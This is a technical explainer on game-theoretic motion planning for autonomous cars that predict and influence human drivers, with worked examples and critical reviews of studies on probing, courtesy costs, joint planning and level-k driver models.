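Engineers call such a system underactuated. The car controls its own steering and acceleration directly, but affects the driver's only through the driver's reaction.

The software improves the car's plan by following the gradient of the car's reward. By the chain rule, this gradient has two parts:

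d*R*ᴬ/d*q* = ∂*R*ᴬ/∂*q* + (∂*R*ᴬ/∂*u*)(∂*u*\*/∂*q*).

The first part is the direct effect of changing the car's plan while the driver's stays the same. The second part, the influence term, accounts for how the driver's plan shifts in response and how much that shift affects the car.

The difficulty is ∂*u*\*/∂*q*, because *u*\* comes out of a search and has no formula to differentiate. The implicit function theorem gets around this. At the best response, no small change in *u* would raise the driver's reward, so

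∂*R*ᴴ/∂*u* = 0 at *u* = *u*\*(*q*).

This is true for every *q*, so the left side must stay at zero as *q* changes. Differentiating it with respect to *q* gives

(∂²*R*ᴴ/∂*u*²)(∂*u*\*/∂*q*) + ∂²*R*ᴴ/∂*u*∂*q* = 0,

and therefore

∂*u*\*/∂*q* = −(∂²*R*ᴴ/∂*u*²)⁻¹ (∂²*R*ᴴ/∂*u*∂*q*).

For a five-step plan, the result is a 10-by-10 table with one number for the effect of each of the car's controls on each of the driver's. The matrix to invert is the Hessian from Levine and Koltun's fit, calculated at the predicted plan instead of the recorded one. The other matrix measures how the car's plan changes the slope of the driver's reward. The software calculates both by differentiating the reward formulas, so it doesn't have to repeat the driver's search for every small change in *q*.

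The formula assumes that the driver's controls have no hard limits. A driver who is already braking as hard as possible can't brake harder, but the formula may still predict that they will. It also describes only small changes in the driver's response. If a slightly later merge would make the driver pass instead of yield, the gradient doesn't predict the jump from one manoeuvre to the other.

### An example with one number for each vehicle

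Suppose each vehicle chooses only a speed. The car travels at *r*, and the driver behind it chooses *h* to maximise

−(*h* − *a*)² − *k*(*h* − *r*)²,

where *a* is the driver's preferred speed and *k* is the weight on matching the car's speed. Setting the slope to zero gives

*h* = (*a* + *kr*)/(1 + *k*).

If *r* changes by 1, *h* changes by *k*/(1 + *k*). The general formula gives the same answer, because the second derivative with respect to *h* is −2(1 + *k*) and the mixed second derivative is 2*k*. With *k* = 1, the driver's speed changes by half as much as the car's.

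Suppose the car and the driver both prefer 30 metres per second, but the car's designers also want the driver to slow to 26. They give the car the reward −(*r* − 30)² − (*h* − 26)². At *r* = 30 the driver also travels at 30, and the direct part of the gradient is zero. The influence term is −2 × (30 − 26) × ½ = −4, so the car can raise its reward by slowing down. The car's best speed is 28.4, which brings the driver down to 29.2 and raises the car's reward from −16 to −12.8. A planner that treated the driver's speed as fixed would stay at 30.

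This gain depends on knowing *k*. If the driver's true *k* is 0.25, only a fifth of the change passes on to the driver, who slows to 29.7. The car's reward is then −16.1, slightly worse than if it had not tried to influence the driver.

### Why the driver is a follower

Dragan objects to solving the full game between driver and car, and Sadigh notes that no known method solves it when the actions are continuous, as steering and acceleration are. In the nested problem, the driver instead guesses the car's plan from its movements so far and responds without trying to change it. Sadigh assumes the guess is correct, so the driver in the formulas responds to the car's actual plan.

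Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game. Leading is an advantage. In the speed example, if each side took the other's speed as given, both would settle at 30 and the car's reward would be −16. A leader can always choose the speed it would have settled on anyway, so it does at least as well, provided the driver follows.

Real drivers can also try to change the car's plan. When a car starts edging over, for example, a driver may speed up to close the gap so that the car gives up. The model leaves this out because its driver treats the car's plan as fixed. Sadigh acknowledges that the model would not work well in adversarial situations and proposes it for everyday ones.

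### Making drivers slow down, change lane or go first

Sadigh tested whether the planner could produce a chosen effect on a driver. In the control condition, the car's reward covered only ordinary goals such as avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the experimental condition, the reward also included a term for the action the human driver was meant to take. The engineers wrote no rules for causing that action, but the planner produced the intended effect in each of three scenarios.

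| Effect in the car's reward | What the car did | Effect on the human drivers, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| A lower speed for the driver | Merged in front of the driver | They drove more slowly (p < 0.0001) |
| A position further left, or further right | Blocked two lanes, leaving the third free | They moved further left (p < 0.0001) or right (p < 0.001) |
| The driver crosses an intersection first | Backed up slightly | More of them went first (p < 0.0001) |

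Ten people took part, all with at least two years of driving experience. They used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple simulator, which showed the road in two dimensions from above, used the simplified vehicle motion described earlier, and had each person interact with one autonomous car. The software planned at most half a second ahead, so each block or merge resulted from many short plans rather than one complete plan made in advance.

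Sadigh also compared the participants with a simulated driver who followed the model exactly. The real drivers' speeds and positions shifted in the predicted direction but did not match the simulated driver's.

The study shows that drivers brake when a car cuts in and go around one that blocks their lane. It is weaker evidence for the driver model, because the car in the control condition did not try to influence anyone. A car following a fixed script for cutting in might have slowed people just as much. The study also did not vary the assumed horizon, so it can't show whether half a second was a good choice.

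Sadigh and colleagues found that the car affected people even without a special reward term for doing so, merging in front of a driver when this helped it reach its own goal faster. According to *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a car that plans around drivers' responses is more efficient than one that treats drivers as moving obstacles.

### Probing a driver to learn their weights

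The planner described so far uses the same weights for every driver, but some drivers would never brake for a merging car. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) let the car estimate what kind of driver it is dealing with and choose actions that improve the estimate.

The software keeps a belief *b*(*θ*), which is the probability that the driver is of type *θ*. Each type has its own reward weights. When the driver acts, the software updates the belief:

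new *b*(*θ*) ∝ old *b*(*θ*) × *P*(*u* | *s*, *q*, *θ*),

where *P* is the noisily rational probability that a driver of that type would take the observed action. Entropy measures how uncertain the belief is:

Ent(*b*) = −Σ *b*(*θ*) log *b*(*θ*).

The car's reward is the drop in entropy plus *λ* times its ordinary reward, where *λ* is a constant that the designers choose by experiment. The ordinary reward is included partly so that the car still avoids collisions while it tests people. The software computes each type's best response separately and averages the resulting gradients, weighting each type by its probability.

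For example, suppose a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the car stays in its lane, both types of driver carry on as before, so the car learns nothing. Suppose instead it nudges towards the driver's lane, and an attentive driver brakes 80 per cent of the time and a distracted one 20 per cent. If the driver brakes, the probability of "attentive" rises to 0.8 and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. If the driver brakes again at a second nudge, the probability rises to 0.94.

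Sadigh and colleagues modeled these two types in their tests by fitting one driver model to demonstrations and then adjusting its weight on avoiding collisions by hand, making it lower for the distracted driver than for the attentive one. With these models, the planner produced a different probe in each of three scenarios. It nudged into the driver's lane on a highway, braked in front of a following driver, and inched forward into an intersection.

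They then tested the method on eight people aged 21 to 26 in the same kind of two-dimensional simulator. Participants watched the road and avoided collisions in the attentive condition, and played a game on a phone while driving in the distracted condition. Each person drove with a car that probed and with one that only observed. Across all drives, the software assigned "attentive" an average probability of 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. The probing car's estimates were significantly closer to the truth than the observing car's for both kinds of driver (p < 0.0001 for each). In simulations, passive observation sometimes led to misclassifying drivers in both directions.

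The car also adjusted its probes as it learned. If the driver was distracted, the car moved back to its own lane, braked less sharply, or stopped at the intersection and sometimes backed up to make room. Probing is still riskiest with the distracted drivers it is meant to detect, because they may not notice a car braking in front of them. Sadigh found that with the ordinary reward, the car sometimes came dangerously close to the other vehicle, collided with it or ran off the road during the experiments.

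The two types in this test were also easy to tell apart, because playing a phone game greatly changes how a person drives. Real drivers vary by degrees and may not match any type on the list. The method assumes that a driver's type stays fixed during the encounter, but Sadigh and colleagues point out that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when probed.

They did not ask whether people would accept being probed. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, find this gap throughout the field. Most tests of such planners measure speed and safety margins, and few include questions for the other driver about the encounter.

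Probing can also reveal what a driver intends. In one of Sadigh's simulations, the car had to find out whether a driver beside it wanted to merge into its lane. The car slowed down and moved aside, because a driver who wanted to merge would then begin merging. The driver completed the merge sooner than with a passive car, although the car's reward did not include helping the driver.

#### A later probing method

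A car can learn little about a driver's preferences when the driver has no chance to show them. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes a fast driver stuck behind a slower autonomous car. A passive observer concludes that the driver wants to go only as fast as the car ahead.

Their planner chooses the actions it expects to change the belief most, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the current and predicted beliefs. This differs from reducing entropy. Suppose the software is 90 per cent sure of one type, and an observation lowers that to 50 per cent. Entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, which would be a loss under Sadigh and colleagues' reward. The divergence is 0.15 bits, which counts as a gain because the observation corrected an overconfident belief.

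Wang and colleagues tested the method only on simulated drivers. The car started 100 metres ahead, with both vehicles travelling at 20 metres per second, and the driver's true preferred speed was 25. The software considered 30 possible preferred speeds and alternated 5 seconds of probing with 5 seconds of observation. After 50 seconds, the preferred speed it rated most probable was 23.56 metres per second with probing and 19.86 without it.

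The car planned 5 seconds ahead, but its planner modelled the driver as choosing whatever was best for the next step alone. In the early driving model, the two horizons were the same. The simulated driver actually followed the intelligent driver model, a standard formula that sets acceleration from speed and the gap ahead. The planner's assumption about how the driver chose was therefore wrong, but the estimate was still fairly accurate. A person's behaviour may depart from that assumption in ways that make the estimate less accurate.

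Once the estimate passed a threshold, such as 23 metres per second, the car prompted the driver to change lanes by slowing down to block them beside the widest gap in the inner lane. Wang and colleagues present this as helping fast drivers, who would otherwise stay in the slower lane out of habit.

### Adding a cost for inconveniencing people

The nested problem allows the car to exploit a driver's willingness to brake. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) argue that selfish rewards did little harm while cars predicted other drivers' paths and stayed out of their way. Once planners could predict how drivers would react to the car, the same rewards led cars to cut people off and inch forward at intersections. In their view, designers now have to be more careful about what the reward leaves out.

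They add a courtesy cost to the car's own cost, so that the total is

*C* = *C*self + *λ* max(0, *C*driver − *C*alt).

*C*driver is the driver's cost given the car's plan, and *C*alt is what that cost would have been under some better alternative. The weight *λ* sets how much the car gives up to spare the driver. The car is not rewarded for making the driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues base this on Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

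In the speed example, the driver would have no cost if the car stayed at 30 metres per second. The purely selfish car slows to 28.4, which gives the driver a cost of 1.28. With *λ* = 1.5, the car's best speed is 29, so it still influences the driver, but less, and the driver's cost falls to 0.5.

The choice of alternative can matter more than *λ*. Sun and colleagues consider three: the car is absent, the car does whatever is best for the driver, or the car carries on as before. In one simulation, a driver wants to turn right while the car approaches from the left. If the alternative is that the car carries on, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the car goes first at no courtesy cost. Under the other two, the driver would have turned at once, so the car slows and lets the driver go.

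Their planner looked 1 second ahead, in steps of 0.1 seconds. When the car changed lanes in front of a driver, a higher *λ* made it leave a larger gap, and the driver braked less. When the driver was going slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind instead. It also waited for oncoming traffic before turning left, whereas the selfish car turned at once and made the oncoming driver brake.

A car that is courteous to one driver can impose on another. In one simulation, the car's lane was blocked, so it had to use the oncoming lane to get past, and a third vehicle was waiting behind it. With a high enough *λ*, the car backed up to block the third vehicle until the oncoming driver had gone by. Of the two other drivers, the cost function accounted only for the oncoming one.

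Sun and colleagues solve the problem approximately by alternately improving each vehicle's plan while holding the other's fixed. Taken literally, this drops the influence term, because the driver's plan stays fixed while the software adjusts the car's. So although the cars in their simulations leave drivers worse off, the cars' plans may not have relied on drivers reacting.

#### Are human drivers courteous?

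Sun and colleagues also looked for courtesy in 153 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 in California. They used Levine and Koltun's approximation over whole trajectories to fit two cost functions to 100 of the lane changes, one with a courtesy feature and one without. On the other 53, the cost function with the courtesy feature produced paths that were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind.

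The recordings may not show courtesy, though. A driver who leaves a large gap may only be trying not to get hit from behind, and the safety feature gave no special weight to the car behind. Adding courtesy also changed the other weights. Relative to the weight on reaching the target lane, the weight on speed fell by a factor of about 100, and the weight on smooth acceleration rose by about the same factor. The improved fit is therefore poor evidence of how much drivers care about any one of these features.

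Even if human courtesy could be measured reliably, designers would still have to choose *λ*. Sun and colleagues note that a weight learned from people describes how they drive now, which may not be how a car should drive. They suggest that designers could set it higher, particularly for cars with no passengers.

### Planning for both vehicles at once

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, drop the nested problem and search for one plan that covers both vehicles. The plan maximises

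*R*joint = *α* *R*ᴬ + (1 − *α*) *R*ᴴ,

where *α* is a selfishness factor between 0 and 1. The car carries out the first action of its own part and treats the driver's part as a prediction. The prediction thus assumes that the driver also cares about the car's goal.

They tested this on a double merge, in which two vehicles start side by side and each has to move into the other's lane before the road ends. Separating the vehicles takes several seconds, so the planner planned 6 seconds ahead. Each vehicle had five possible actions, which makes 25 combinations per step. With the simulator's 0.2-second steps, the search would have covered 25³⁰ sequences. Using 1-second steps reduced this to 25⁶, or about 244 million. The program usually finished within 0.2 seconds by discarding unpromising sequences.

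Bansal and colleagues argue that the nested approach amounts to *α* = 1 in this task. The car's reward depends only on its own position and on collisions, and the modelled driver always avoids a collision. The planner can therefore choose the actions that maximise the car's reward and rely on the driver to get out of the way.

They ran 325 trials with 19 licensed drivers, who saw a 100- or 200-metre road from above and steered with a keyboard. The participants did not know that software was driving the other vehicle. The table shows how often each side failed to reach its lane in time.

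| Selfishness factor | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver failed | 15.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Autonomous car failed | 52.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

Human drivers and the car both did best at 0.6. Human drivers merged significantly faster at 0.6 than at 1, and the car merged at least as fast. Bansal and colleagues think the selfish car did worse because it predicted that people would plan for its goal instead of their own, and had to change its plan when they didn't. But each factor had only about 50 trials, so the differences in failures between 0.6 and 1 amount to a few merges.

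Participants rated the completely unselfish car (*α* = 0) the least considerate, although among the other cars, they rated the less selfish ones more considerate. The unselfish car's reward did not depend on which lane it was in, so it chose at random between plans that were equally good for the driver, and it often drifted back after starting to merge. Drivers may value predictable behaviour as much as generosity.

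A courtesy cost changes the car's objective but keeps the prediction that drivers pursue their own interests, while joint planning also changes the prediction. If a driver is less cooperative than the chosen *α* implies, the car will wait for help that doesn't come, or move into a gap the driver doesn't intend to leave open. Bansal and colleagues suggest estimating *α* for each driver during the encounter.

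### Rearranging traffic to fit more cars on the road

Designers can also influence drivers for the benefit of traffic as a whole. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, start from the fact that autonomous cars can follow one another closely in a platoon. A human driver keeps a distance *h* from the vehicle ahead, and so does an autonomous car behind a human driver. An autonomous car behind another one needs only a shorter distance *h′*. If a fraction *p* of the vehicles are autonomous and each has length *L*, the average space per vehicle in one lane is

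*L* + *h* − *p*²(*h* − *h′*) in random order,

*L* + *h* − *p*(*h* − *h′*) with all the autonomous cars in one platoon.

The square appears because a short gap needs two autonomous cars in a row, which happens with probability *p*² in random traffic.

Lazar and colleagues prove that the best assignment of vehicles to lanes mixes autonomous and human-driven vehicles in at most one lane. As an invented example, suppose that half the vehicles are autonomous, all are 5 metres long, and gaps are 5 metres within platoons and 30 metres elsewhere. A kilometre of three-lane road then holds about 104 vehicles in random order. Under the best assignment, two lanes are entirely human-driven, the third is about 91 per cent autonomous, and the road holds 127 vehicles. Grouping the autonomous cars together within the mixed lane raises the total to 133.

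To reach such an arrangement, the autonomous cars use the nested planner to make people change lanes or open a gap. Solving the problem for many people at once would take too much computation, so each car models its influence on one human driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed. This simplification ignores the effect on the vehicles behind that driver, which also slow down when the driver brakes.

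Lazar and colleagues also prove limits on the gain. The best arrangement holds at most twice as many vehicles as random order with the same mix in every lane. Once vehicles are in the best lanes, putting them in the best order multiplies the capacity of a road with *n* lanes by at most 2*n*/(2*n* − 1), which is a 20 per cent gain for three lanes. Real traffic can't reach these limits, because they require vehicles and platoon gaps of zero length. With the lengths in the example, the limit for reordering three lanes is about 8 per cent. The capacity formulas also assume everyone is already travelling at normal speed, so they leave out the delay caused when cars make people brake and change lane.

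Autonomous cars can also influence traffic on this scale without cutting in or blocking. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes work on routes and prices in which some passengers of autonomous cars accept a longer route, which reduces congestion on the shorter one. In traffic simulations, the average delay in the best outcome with such passengers was a quarter of that in the worst outcome when everyone chose selfishly. Human drivers on the shorter road benefit, and no one has to predict how they will react to a manoeuvre.

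## Looking further ahead and getting right who reacts to whom

Sadigh's nested planner looks at most half a second ahead and assumes that the driver already knows what the car will do in that time. If the car misses a chance to overtake, or cuts in and causes a crash, either the short horizon or the assumption could be the cause. Fisac and colleagues built a planner that changed both, then ran further simulations to see which change mattered.

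### A 5-second game behind a half-second plan

The planner has two layers. The strategic layer works out how the car and the driver will react to each other over 5 seconds, using a simplified model of motion. The tactical layer plans the car's steering and acceleration for the next 0.5 seconds, using a realistic model of motion. It uses the strategic layer's result as the terminal value of its plan.

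The strategic layer has to solve the game for every state the two cars could be in, which is feasible only if a few numbers are enough to describe each state. On a straight highway, Fisac and colleagues could reduce the usual eight numbers to three: the distance between the cars along the road, the difference in their speeds and the autonomous car's sideways position. This version has 73,831 states and assumes that the driver stays in the left lane. A larger version, with 226,800 states, also lets the driver change lanes.

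The program solves the game backwards in half-second steps.

1. It sets the value of every state beyond the 5 seconds to zero, for both the car and the driver.
2. It moves back one step. For each state and each action the car could take, it scores the driver's possible actions by adding the driver's immediate reward to the driver's value for the state that follows.
3. It turns these scores into probabilities with the noisily rational rule.
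4. It uses the probabilities to work out the car's average reward, including the value of the state that follows, and picks the car's best action.
5. It stores what the state is worth to each of them and returns to step 2, until it reaches the present.

The tactical planner then looks for the plan that maximises

Σ *r*ᴬ(*s*ₜ, *q*ₜ, *u*ₜ) + *V*ᴬ(*s*end),

where the sum covers the next half-second, *r*ᴬ is the car's reward at each step and *V*ᴬ(*s*end) is the stored value of the state in which the plan ends. Drifting towards the next lane for half a second may earn nothing in that time. With the terminal value, the drift becomes worthwhile if the game predicts that the driver will let the car in.

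Fisac and colleagues calculated the values in advance, so the tactical planner only has to look them up. But their tables cover only one driver, and the tables grow exponentially with the number of vehicles. A car would also need a separate table for each kind of road situation.

### Three manoeuvres with a simulated driver

Fisac and colleagues tested the car with a simulated driver rather than real people. The driver was a short-term planner that correctly predicted the car's movements for the next 0.5 seconds. Both vehicles' rewards favoured the left lane, and the car's also favoured being ahead of the driver and travelling slightly faster, at 35 metres per second. A manoeuvre counted as a success if the car passed the driver and ended up in front in the same lane.

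| Scenario | Tactical layer alone (0.5 s) | With the 5 s game, driver stays in lane | With the 5 s game, driver can change lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy merge: the car starts ahead, in the right lane | Merged slowly | Merged quickly | Merged quickly |
| Hard merge: the car starts behind, in the right lane | Passed but stayed in the right lane | Passed and merged in front | Passed and merged in front |
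| Overtaking: the car starts behind, in the same lane | Sped up, then braked and stayed behind | Moved right, passed and moved back | Closed in from behind, then passed on the left if the driver moved over and on the right if not |

These case studies don't report success rates over repeated runs, and "success" means only that the car achieved what its designers had rewarded. While overtaking, it reached 39.94 m/s (144 km/h), almost 5 m/s above its target speed. With the larger game, it tailgated the driver because the game predicted that this would give the driver a reason to move over. Fisac and colleagues note that designers can include other people's comfort and safety in the reward.

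### Was it the horizon or the assumption?

The game lets the car plan further ahead and changes what the car assumes about the driver. To separate the two effects, Fisac and colleagues removed the game and ran the 2-second version of the tactical planner, starting its search from three different manoeuvres (steering hard left, steering hard right and going straight). The car still failed to overtake, with or without the influence term from Sadigh's gradient. It accelerated towards the driver, predicting that the driver would speed up to avoid a collision. The driver did speed up, and the car stayed behind.

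Fisac and colleagues take this as evidence that a longer horizon is not enough. However, the simulated driver in this test knew the car's plan, as the planner assumed, so a false assumption about the driver's knowledge can't explain the failure. Two seconds may have been too short. A car travelling at 35 metres per second gains only 10 metres in 2 seconds on a driver travelling at 30, which leaves little time to pull out, pass and move back in.

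In their next test, the driver held a constant 24 metres per second and did not respond to the car at all. At every step, the 2-second planner predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second. The car ended up braking abruptly and staying behind. Replanning did not correct the mistake because every new plan began with the same prediction. The delay matters because a car closing at 11 metres per second can avoid a collision by braking at 1.5 metres per second squared if it starts 40 metres away, but it needs to brake at 5 if it starts 12 metres away. Fisac and colleagues don't report testing the two-layer planner against the same driver, so we can't tell whether it would have done better.

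In the hard merge, adding the influence term to the tactical layer caused a collision. With either version of the game, the car steered into the left lane before it had passed the driver, even though it was looking 5 seconds ahead. One version became similarly aggressive when overtaking. In other situations the term made no difference, and it took a lot of computation, so Fisac and colleagues left it out of their main tests.

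They blame the collision on the assumption that the driver foresees the car's plan and makes way in advance. But the simulated driver did foresee the next half-second, and the tactical plan was no longer than that. Another mismatch may have contributed, because the planner modeled the driver as also taking the 5-second value into account, whereas Fisac and colleagues describe the simulated driver as a simple low-level planner. A planner can overestimate the car's influence if its model of what the driver wants is wrong, even if its model of what the driver knows is right.

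A cleaner experiment would solve the same 5-second game twice, once with a driver who reacts step by step and once with a driver who knows the car's whole plan from the start. Any difference in the results would come only from the assumption about how the driver reacts.

### Knowing a plan in advance and reacting to it as it unfolds

In game theory, an open-loop solution has every player commit to a whole sequence of actions at the start. In a feedback solution, each player follows a rule that gives an action for every state that might arise. Rowold, Langmann and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames*, explain that the two give the same path when there is only one player and nothing unexpected happens. With two players they generally differ, even without surprises. According to *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025), the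 paths do coincide in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, if each kind of solution is unique. Driving is not such a game, because both drivers lose in a crash.

A hypothetical merge with two moves shows how the solutions differ. The driver moves first and either makes room, losing 1, or holds speed, losing nothing. The car then either merges, gaining 5, or waits, gaining nothing. If the car merges when there is no room, they collide and each loses 100.

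In the open-loop solution with the car as leader, the car can commit to merging and the driver knows it. The driver makes room, because losing 1 is better than losing 100. In the feedback solution, the car can see whether there is room before it moves. If there is none, it will wait, since waiting is better than crashing. A driver who understands this holds speed and loses nothing. The open-loop planner therefore relies on a gap that would open only in response to a threat the car would not carry out.

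Sadigh's planner and the 2-second planner both make open-loop predictions of the driver's response. They replan at every step, so the car reacts to what happens, but within each plan the driver responds to the car's entire future path. In the 5-second game, which uses feedback, the modelled driver responds at each step only to the current state and the car's current action.

Sadigh defends the open-loop assumption on the grounds that a driver can extrapolate the car's path, which works for half a second but not for several seconds. Suppose the car starts to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared while the driver expects it to keep its speed. The driver's prediction is wrong by 0.4 metres after half a second, 6 metres after 2 seconds and 37.5 metres after 5 seconds. A lane change that the car will begin a second from now may not show in its present movement. A planner with a 2-second horizon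 still assumes that the driver will start reacting to the lane change immediately, and the plan may look safe because of that early reaction. Extending the horizon without changing the assumption can therefore make a car more dangerous.

Rowold and colleagues tested what happens when two cars' planners use different assumptions. In simulated races, a car travelling at 30 metres per second had to stay ahead of a faster one that started 50 metres behind. They ran each pairing of planners 260 times.

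| Leading car's planner | Trailing car's planner | Races with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Open-loop | 0% |
| Feedback | Feedback | 0% |
| Feedback | Open-loop | 1.94% |
| Open-loop | Feedback | 10.55% |
| Predicts constant speed | Predicts constant speed | 10.77% |

In the worst mismatch, the cars collided about as often as two cars that ignored each other's reactions. When Rowold and colleagues increased the trailing car's collision penalty tenfold, the mismatched pairs collided in at most 0.39 per cent of races. Racing cars try to obstruct each other, so these rates don't apply to ordinary roads, but they show that a planner that is safe with a partner sharing its assumption can be unsafe with one that doesn't.

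Human drivers probably fit neither description exactly. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (Janani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents often see only some of the others at any moment, and gives a method for finding equilibria in such cases. It works the method out fully for games with linear motion and quadratic costs. A driver who checks the mirror every few seconds might be modelled this way, as reacting to the car behind only while looking at it.

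### How many layers of reasoning a driver uses

Looking further ahead in time is different from reasoning more deeply about other people. A driver could plan 5 seconds ahead while treating every other car as an obstacle, or plan half a second ahead while allowing for how other drivers will react.

Level-k models describe how deeply a driver reasons about other drivers' reactions. A level-0 driver ignores those reactions and treats other cars as stationary objects. A level-1 driver assumes everyone else is level-0 and chooses a best response. A level-2 driver assumes everyone else is level-1, and so on. In the noisily rational version, drivers at level 1 and above tend towards the best response but don't always choose it.

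*Anytime Game-Theoretic Planning with Active Reasoning About Humans’ Latent States* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two cars side by side at 12 metres per second, one of which has to merge into the other's lane. A level-1 driver expects the other car to carry on, and so gives way. A level-2 driver expects the other driver to give way, and so goes first. If one driver is level-1 and the other level-2, the merge goes smoothly. Two level-1 drivers both wait, and two level-2 drivers may collide. All these drivers add up discounted reward with no cut-off, so a longer horizon would not solve either problem.

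The follower in a nested plan always responds correctly to what the car is about to do, whereas a level-k driver responds to what they believe the car will do, and may be wrong. Tian and colleagues therefore built a planner that estimates each driver's level and how noisily the driver chooses, and that nudges the car towards the other lane to learn more. It plans 4 seconds ahead and adds a terminal value that depends on the estimated level.

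Tian and colleagues compared their planner with Fisac and colleagues' strategic planner, which uses feedback but still treats the driver as the follower at every step. In one simulation, a level-2 driver started behind the car. The strategic planner began a dangerous merge because it predicted that the driver would yield, whereas Tian and colleagues' planner nudged, detected that the driver was not giving way, and yielded. Across their simulations, their planner avoided both collisions and deadlocks more than 95 per cent of the time. The strategic planner did acceptably with level-1 drivers, though less well the noisier their choices were. It did noticeably worse with level-2 drivers, so getting the order of events right did not make up for misjudging who would give way.

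The simulated drivers followed the same level-k model that Tian and colleagues' planner assumed, which gave the planner an advantage. The researchers also tested the planners on ten people, who controlled the other car's acceleration with a pedal and met each planner three times. The planners that estimated levels were again safer than the one that assumed a follower. The software classified about 60 per cent of the participants as level-1, but it could not have assigned anyone a level above 2.

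Designers can also assign the roles of leader and follower by right of way, as Li (2021) does in *Game-Theoretic and Set-Based Methods for Safe Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*. The autonomous car therefore does not always lead. Li also simulates a car that uses level-k models of the other driver. It merges ahead of a level-1 driver but behind a level-2 driver.

### Inferring levels from recorded traffic

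The assumption about who reacts to whom affects the inferred reward as well as the car's plan. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) estimates drivers' levels and reward weights together. For a given set of weights, the program computes how a driver at each level would act. It then goes through a recording in half-second steps and raises the probability of whichever level best predicts each action. After that, it adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions more likely, averaged over the levels, and repeats the process.

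They used 30 filmed merges for fitting and 15 for testing, and compared their method with two that fix the drivers' reasoning in advance. The first assumes that every driver reasons one level deep. The second makes one driver the leader and the other the follower, and gives each driver the other's recorded path.

| Assumption about the drivers | Correct predictions of who yields | What the fit implies about the driver with right of way |
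|---|---|---|
| Levels inferred from the recording | 93% | Cares mostly about progress and comfort |
| Everyone reasons one level deep | 73% | Cares mostly about safety and comfort |
| Fixed leader and follower | 60% | Safety in some fitting runs, progress in others |

Inferring the levels also reduced the average distance between the reconstructed and recorded paths, by 38 per cent compared with one-level reasoning and 55 per cent compared with fixed roles. In one test merge, both drivers sped up, then the driver in the through lane slowed and the other merged. The one-level model produced a deadlock in which both hesitated until the end of the lane forced one to merge. The leader-follower model predicted that the wrong driver would yield.

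With 15 test merges, the percentages correspond to about 14, 11 and 9 correct predictions. The method also has an extra unknown for each driver, which gives it more ways to fit the same recording. A driver who refuses to give way may expect the other driver to yield, or may care little about safety, and 30 merges are limited evidence for telling these apart. The method keeps each driver's level constant during a merge, although Tian and colleagues noticed that drivers sometimes seemed to compete for an advantage at the start.

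Whole-number levels may also be too coarse. *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes* (2022) allows levels in between and finds that most drivers' behaviour in recordings from the US 101 highway is consistent with such a model. The extra levels make the model more flexible, so a good fit again doesn't prove that drivers reason in levels. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, warns that in games that assume an equilibrium, a small change in the reward weights can switch the prediction from yielding to merging aggressively. Modest errors in a fitted reward can therefore have large effects.

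### Do newer planners work with people?

Researchers still test most game-theoretic planners on software. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested a level-k planner at simulated intersections. *Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* (2025) describes experiments with a real shuttle bus, but they were meant to validate the planning method, not to measure how drivers respond to it. In one test in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), two cars both act as leader. In another, a car meets one that holds a constant speed of 0.4 metres per second without responding. Software drives the other car in both tests.

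In the closest recent test with people, Scarì and colleagues (2025) put pairs of participants in a virtual-reality merging simulator and told them they would be driving only with each other. But in half the trials, Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 planner controlled the other car. This tested the follower assumption on drivers who had no reason to think a machine was planning around them. Tools for such tests are becoming easier to use. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) lets people use a keyboard or steering wheel to drive against a motion planner and records what they do, so researchers could run a follower model, a feedback game and a level-k planner against the same drivers.

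## Short-sighted collaborators in handovers and shared tasks

When a robot hands someone a mug or shares a list of jobs with them, both are working towards the same result, so designers can give them a single reward function. That doesn't work for a car and the stranger it merges in front of. Designers still have to decide how well to assume the person plans for the shared result. Dragan describes two models of the person, a perfect collaborator and a myopic one.

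### The perfect collaborator

Let *q* be the robot's plan, *u* the person's plan and *R* the total shared reward from the present state *s*₀ to the end of the task. The perfect-collaborator model assumes that the person will carry out their part of the best joint plan:

(*q*\*, *u*\*) = the pair (*q*, *u*) that maximises *R*(*s*₀, *q*, *u*).

As in Bansal and colleagues' lane merges, the robot makes one plan for itself and the person, and uses the person's part to predict what they will do. This prediction usually fails at the first step, because people may want something slightly different, may not know what the robot is trying to do, or may plan imperfectly. Dragan found the model useful anyway, as long as the robot keeps replanning for both of them from wherever the person has gone.

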